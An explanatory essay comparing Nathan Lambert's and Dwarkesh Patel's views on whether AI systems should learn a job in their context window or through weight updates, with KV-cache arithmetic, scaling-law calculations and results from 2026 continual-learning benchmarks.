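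One source of friction is that AI agents are best at improving a single number. They can already run experiments that lower a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. But a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful, and the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. In Lambert's experience, more than 90% of the challenge of good post-training is in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. He remembers similar hype during his PhD about AutoML, software that was supposed to design neural networks automatically, and says it never changed his job.

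Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest cannot, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose that 90% of AI research can be divided among agents. Ten agents would then make it about five times as fast, but ten thousand would make it slightly less than ten times as fast, because the other 10% would take as long as before. Lambert thinks the part that can't be divided is mainly the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 tasks for them every day.

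But p may not stay at 90%. If AI also learns to choose the tasks, the ceiling rises, and Lambert's argument depends on this happening slowly. METR's later estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to doesn't settle the question, because a single doubling is well within the formula's limit, while a takeoff would need further doublings that come sooner and sooner.

Continual learning may matter more here than Lambert's reply to Patel suggests. Lambert says extra agents add little partly because the models are so similar and draw on the same range of solutions. Ten thousand human researchers would have more varied ideas, in part because each has learned from years of different projects. Agents with identical fixed weights have no such history unless somebody puts one into their context. If this similarity causes much of the friction, a lack of continual learning does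 slow AI research, as Patel originally feared.

Patel has since become more bullish than Lambert on AI research. In March, Lambert did not think language models would take top researchers' jobs "any time soon."

### From free to underexplored

Lambert has since become more tentative about self-improvement. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, a 22 September podcast episode with a researcher at Epoch AI, Lambert (2026) says a big takeaway was how uncertain both of them were about where AI is heading. In his talks that fall, he also discussed which of his own research projects AI could nearly automate. He had already said in March that AI was making research much easier, so this is not a retraction.

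In August 2025 Lambert said that scaling was all developers needed for continual learning. On 30 November 2026 he published a list of important research questions that he considers vastly underexplored, and the first is how to design environments for context management that allow new ways of using language models. He still looks to context for the solution, but he now treats managing it as a research problem.

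Lambert's own work is mostly on the weights. He expects companies that work with open models, whose weights anyone can download, to make training efficient models for specialized domains a core offering. A publisher could use such a service to train a model on its editors' corrections, perhaps once a quarter, and give it the archive as context between training runs. That would be cheaper than competing with the leading labs. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University on 20 November, Lambert (2026) warned that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly becoming less accessible because it takes so many resources.

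## Six months of work experience: keep it in context or train it into the weights?

Employers often say that a new hire takes six months or more to become a net benefit. Patel repeats this in his June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, as evidence that people have to learn at work. He then considers the objection that those six months might fit into the context window. A model could then learn a job the way Lambert proposes, with its weights unchanged.

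### How many tokens is half a year?

To estimate how many tokens work experience takes up, Epoch AI imagines a worker who reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers, and thinks in words for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds another 60,000. Epoch rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 36 million a year with no days off. It says roughly 40 million tokens might hold several months of work experience, but by its own arithmetic they would hold more than a year, and six months would need only about 18 million.

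This is the strongest form of Lambert's case. If context lengths keep growing thirtyfold a year, a window of one million tokens would reach 18 million in about ten months. Epoch also suggests that a model could spend idle hours reviewing its recent work and connecting the new information, so that it would carry forward something better than a quick summary.

However, much of a job is never put into words. If software records the worker's screen twice a second, at 250 tokens per image, a million tokens cover 33 minutes. Six months of eight-hour days, or about 1,000 hours, would take 1.8 billion tokens, a hundred times as many as the text version. That is closer to what Patel's video editor would need.

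Models also can't always make good use of a long window. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business, they sometimes behave erratically and lose large sums well before the window is full. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Patel that models may get worse at long contexts when developers have trained them on shorter ones. Cost can also limit the window's length. According to Epoch, Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take 10 million tokens because it was too expensive to run.

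### What 320 KB per token adds up to

Most of the expense comes from the way a transformer, the standard design for language models, uses its context. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When it produces a new token, it compares the current position with the stored keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, then combines their values. The software saves the keys and values in a store called the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

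Patel's example is Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. Each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 numbers of two bytes, so one token takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB.

| What the context holds | Tokens | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| Half of a one-million-token window | 500,000 | 160 GB |
| Six months of reading and verbal thought | 18 million | 5.8 TB |
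| Epoch's round figure | 40 million | 12.8 TB |
| Six months of screen recordings | 1.8 billion | 576 TB |

The model's weights take up 140 GB, so at half a million tokens the cache is larger than the model. One user's cache of forty million tokens would fill 160 chips with 80 GB of memory each. With ordinary attention, the hardware would also have to read the whole cache to generate each new token.

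The text itself is tiny by comparison. Forty million tokens of English come to about 160 MB, which fits on a memory stick. A company can easily keep the full record of a job, but it can't easily have the model attend to all of it at once. The text's small size also makes another of Patel's figures a poor measure of how much the model has learned. He calculates that the cache stores about 35 million times as much per token as the weights do after training (70 billion weights of 16 bits, divided by 15 trillion training tokens, is 0.075 bits per token), but the cache mostly holds the same few words in a very bulky form.

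Newer designs need less memory. DeepSeek V3 stores a compressed list in each layer instead of full keys and values. This takes about 70 KB per token, so it would bring the cache for 40 million tokens down to 2.8 TB. With sparse attention, the model reads only part of the cache for each new token, which mainly saves computation. KV cache compaction replaces a long cache with a shorter one that has nearly the same effect. Patel mentions these last two methods but doubts that architecture is the real bottleneck. His main objection to relying on context would remain even if memory were unlimited.

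### Patel's reasons for using the weights

Patel thinks learning means compression. After six months, a good editor has forgotten most of what happened and kept the right intuitions. He contrasts such an editor with people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but, he says, struggle with abstractions. The analogy is shaky, because a model with a complete record doesn't have to treat every line as equally important. A model can also compress its experience without changing its weights, as it does when it writes itself a summary.

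His argument about waste is better. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI lab's computing power goes to serving users, and none of that work improves the model, even though this is where the model is used in real organizations and makes its real mistakes. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. Keeping lessons from all users in an ever-growing cache is clearly impractical, so they would have to go into the weights. But this argument is about improving one model for the whole economy, while the newsletter editor only needs hers to learn one job.

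Patel also explains why developers can't just train the model for each job in advance. Such training requires a task that the model can repeat thousands of times from the same starting point, as well as a result that a program can check. A thousand agents can each try to add a feature to an identical copy of a software project. But Amazon would detect and block them if they all practiced the same checkout, and nobody can replay a court case or an election campaign. The model has to learn this kind of work from events that happen only once.

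Patel admits that this is hard to do in the weights, because one job provides so little data to train on. He therefore considers continual learning and sample efficiency closely linked problems.

### A data gap of 50,000 times or more

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published on 8 June 2026, Patel compares how much language people and models learn from. He assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Developers train the best models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total and 100 trillion is 500,000 times, so his figure of "close to a million fold" is at the upper end of the range.

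Counting everything a child sees and feels narrows the gap. Patel puts that input at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would leave a gap of very roughly 100 to 10,000 times. He replies that blind and deaf people receive much less of this input and are just as intelligent. He also doubts that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, because he puts the human genome at about 3 GB, far too small to hold the terabytes of weights in a frontier model.

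Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps a big enough model would close the gap. Patel says that even unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. This follows from the scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with their Chinchilla model. It gives the model's loss, or prediction error, as

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computation between N and D in the best way, the parameter term ends up at 0.28/0.34, or about 82%, of the data term. Making N infinite removes the parameter term, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss is back where it was. The developer can therefore divide the data by

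(1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel's tenfold figure is about right. Developers now often train on more data than this balance calls for, which makes the saving somewhat larger. For Llama 3 70B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same formula gives about twelvefold. Both figures are far below 50,000. But the formula only describes how well a model predicts text, and a small drop in loss could matter much more for some skills than for others.

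Pretraining is also an odd thing to compare with starting a job, because an adult starts with decades of prior learning. It is fairer to compare how much more data the adult and a trained model each need. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its documentation once, and Patel agrees that models learn efficiently in context. So the data gap is mainly a problem for his own proposal to train the lessons of a job into the weights, and hardly counts against Lambert's proposal to keep them in context.

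But learning in context has not been enough for every skill. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, but developers still pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, even for models that have already read most of the internet. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

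### Teaching the model with its own better-informed self

Patel finds on-policy self-distillation the most promising method. It is a version of context distillation, described earlier, in which the model trains on its own writing. Suppose the editor has spent a week correcting drafts, and the whole session is still in the context window. The software runs the model in two roles with the same weights: a teacher with the session in its context and a student without it.

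1. The student gets an ordinary assignment, such as an opening for a piece about rents, and begins "But what does this mean".
2. The teacher reads the same assignment and the same unfinished sentence, along with the week's corrections. At each token, it works out how probable it would have made every possible next word. It would have given "But what does" a very low probability.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities move toward the teacher's.
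4. The software repeats this over many assignments and then discards the session.

Training moves p(next token | text so far; w) toward p(next token | c, text so far; w), where c is the session and the teacher stays fixed.

The teacher supplies the standard, so nobody has to write a program that recognizes good prose. The student also gets much more feedback than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because a thousand-token answer gives a thousand comparisons instead of one reward. The student changes only where the week's lessons would have made it write differently, instead of memorizing the week's transcript, and this should limit the damage to its other abilities.

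One weakness is that after the student makes a mistake, the teacher can only show it how to continue a bad sentence. Patel mentions a possible fix in which the teacher rewrites the answer from the error onward. A deeper limitation is that the student cannot learn anything the teacher failed to pick up from context, so Patel's method needs Lambert's to work first. For example, if the model can't learn which tangents readers will sit through from six months of drafts in context, distillation can't teach the student that either.

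Patel also describes a more speculative idea that he calls dreaming. The model would build a simulation of the user's work and practice in it, using a lot of computation to make up for scarce experience. EfficientZero, an earlier system, did something similar with Atari games, which are much easier to simulate than a newsletter's readers. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice, because it played dozens of imagined moves for every real one.

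### What the experiments show

Three evaluations from the summer of 2026 are relevant to the dispute, but none compares a strong model given the full record of its work in context with the same model trained on that record.

The best evidence for keeping experience in context comes from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which contains sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing column names and scores higher for using fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

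A strong model can score well on such tasks without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its experience and once with its memory wiped before every task, and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25%. That is about the highest gain any system achieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% when it kept everything in context and 18.2% when it kept a notepad. With GPT-5.4, full context and an automatic memory system called Mem0 both gained about 20%, while ACE, which maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost.

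So for sequences of this length, keeping the whole record usually works at least as well as having the model decide what to write down. However, the sequences contain only tens of tasks, and the researchers tested no method that changes the weights. In *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), the lead researcher says that the tasks may have been too short to expose the limits of context, and that he prefers learning in the weights. Some failures also had nothing to do with storage. For example, one agent had the relevant information in its notepad but dismissed it as belonging to a different study.

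Harrington and colleagues did test weight updates. They ran eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and varied what changed from one stage to the next. In one test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Only a form of self-distillation, with the model's previous version as the teacher, finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

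Self-distillation also did well at a noisier task, predicting from annual reports whether a company's shares would rise over the next 30 days. As training moved through the reports from 2015 to 2020, its accuracy on later years rose from about 50% to about 62%. The methods that only rewrote instructions got worse on later years. These two tests are the clearest support for Patel, since the model had to build up lessons slowly and apply them to new material.

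The results were different when the model had to replace old facts. Harrington and colleagues took four snapshots of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and trained the model on what had changed. Under self-distillation, its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model learned the new facts best with GEPA, but it scored only 0.24 on them and also did worse on old ones. Among the methods that change weights, reinforcement learning did best, with an average improvement of only 1.6 points. An editor who turned against rhetorical questions this year needs the model to make this kind of revision, but no method did it well.

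Harrington and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt is not enough in most of their settings. Their conclusion may not hold for frontier models, which use context far better than an 8-billion-parameter model. The prompt-based methods they tested also used rewritten instructions or a playbook, rather than the complete record that did best in Continual Learning Bench.

The third evaluation supports neither side very well. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared memory designs on task sequences arranged so that earlier solutions or evidence would be useful later, and on sequences without that arrangement. On the second kind, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

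Other researchers have found the same kind of harm and a partial fix. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had agents repair code and save useful instructions as they went. An agent that used one shared memory for everything did slightly worse than an agent that never updated its memory. An agent given only instructions from the same family of tasks did better than both. For the newsletter, this would mean keeping lessons about headlines separate from lessons about interviews. In *SCLATE* (2026), all ten models did better with every memory setup than with none, but adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

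### What has shipped

Cursor Tab, the autocomplete feature of the Cursor programming tool, already updates its weights based on which of its suggested edits programmers accept. Patel says it handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. An editor who made 50 corrections a day would need about 22,000 years to produce as many examples as Cursor Tab gets in one day. Cursor Tab shows that a company can keep training a model safely enough while people use it, but the model learns one skill from all its users rather than each person's job.

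The leading labs' agents have so far been closer to Lambert's approach. No widely used agent yet learns each customer's job by updating its weights, although Amodei thought continual learning would prove easier than it looks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark released in October, describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as relying on memory files and reusable skills, with some freedom to choose what to save.

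The benchmark also gives an idea of how well such agents do realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. The agents kept their notes throughout, while their weights stayed fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments and got through all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Feedback and a second try added a median of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems. The scoring is strict because a submission has to meet all its criteria, about 27 on average, and an agent that fails one assignment also forfeits the later ones in that task. There was no comparison run without the notes, so the scores can't be used to tell how much of the success came from learning.

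Patel instead expects that by the end of 2027, an AI will work alongside a person for a full week within one context window, and the person will then give it a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, training would move what the AI learned that week into the base model, perhaps by self-distillation or dreaming, making everyone's AI a little better. He thinks this would be the main way models improve by then. But a person who gives a thumbs up for a week's work also approves whatever the AI did badly that week, and the editor would get only 26 of these ratings in six months. More detailed corrections would have to come from the session itself, so the model would still need to understand them in context before training could make them last.
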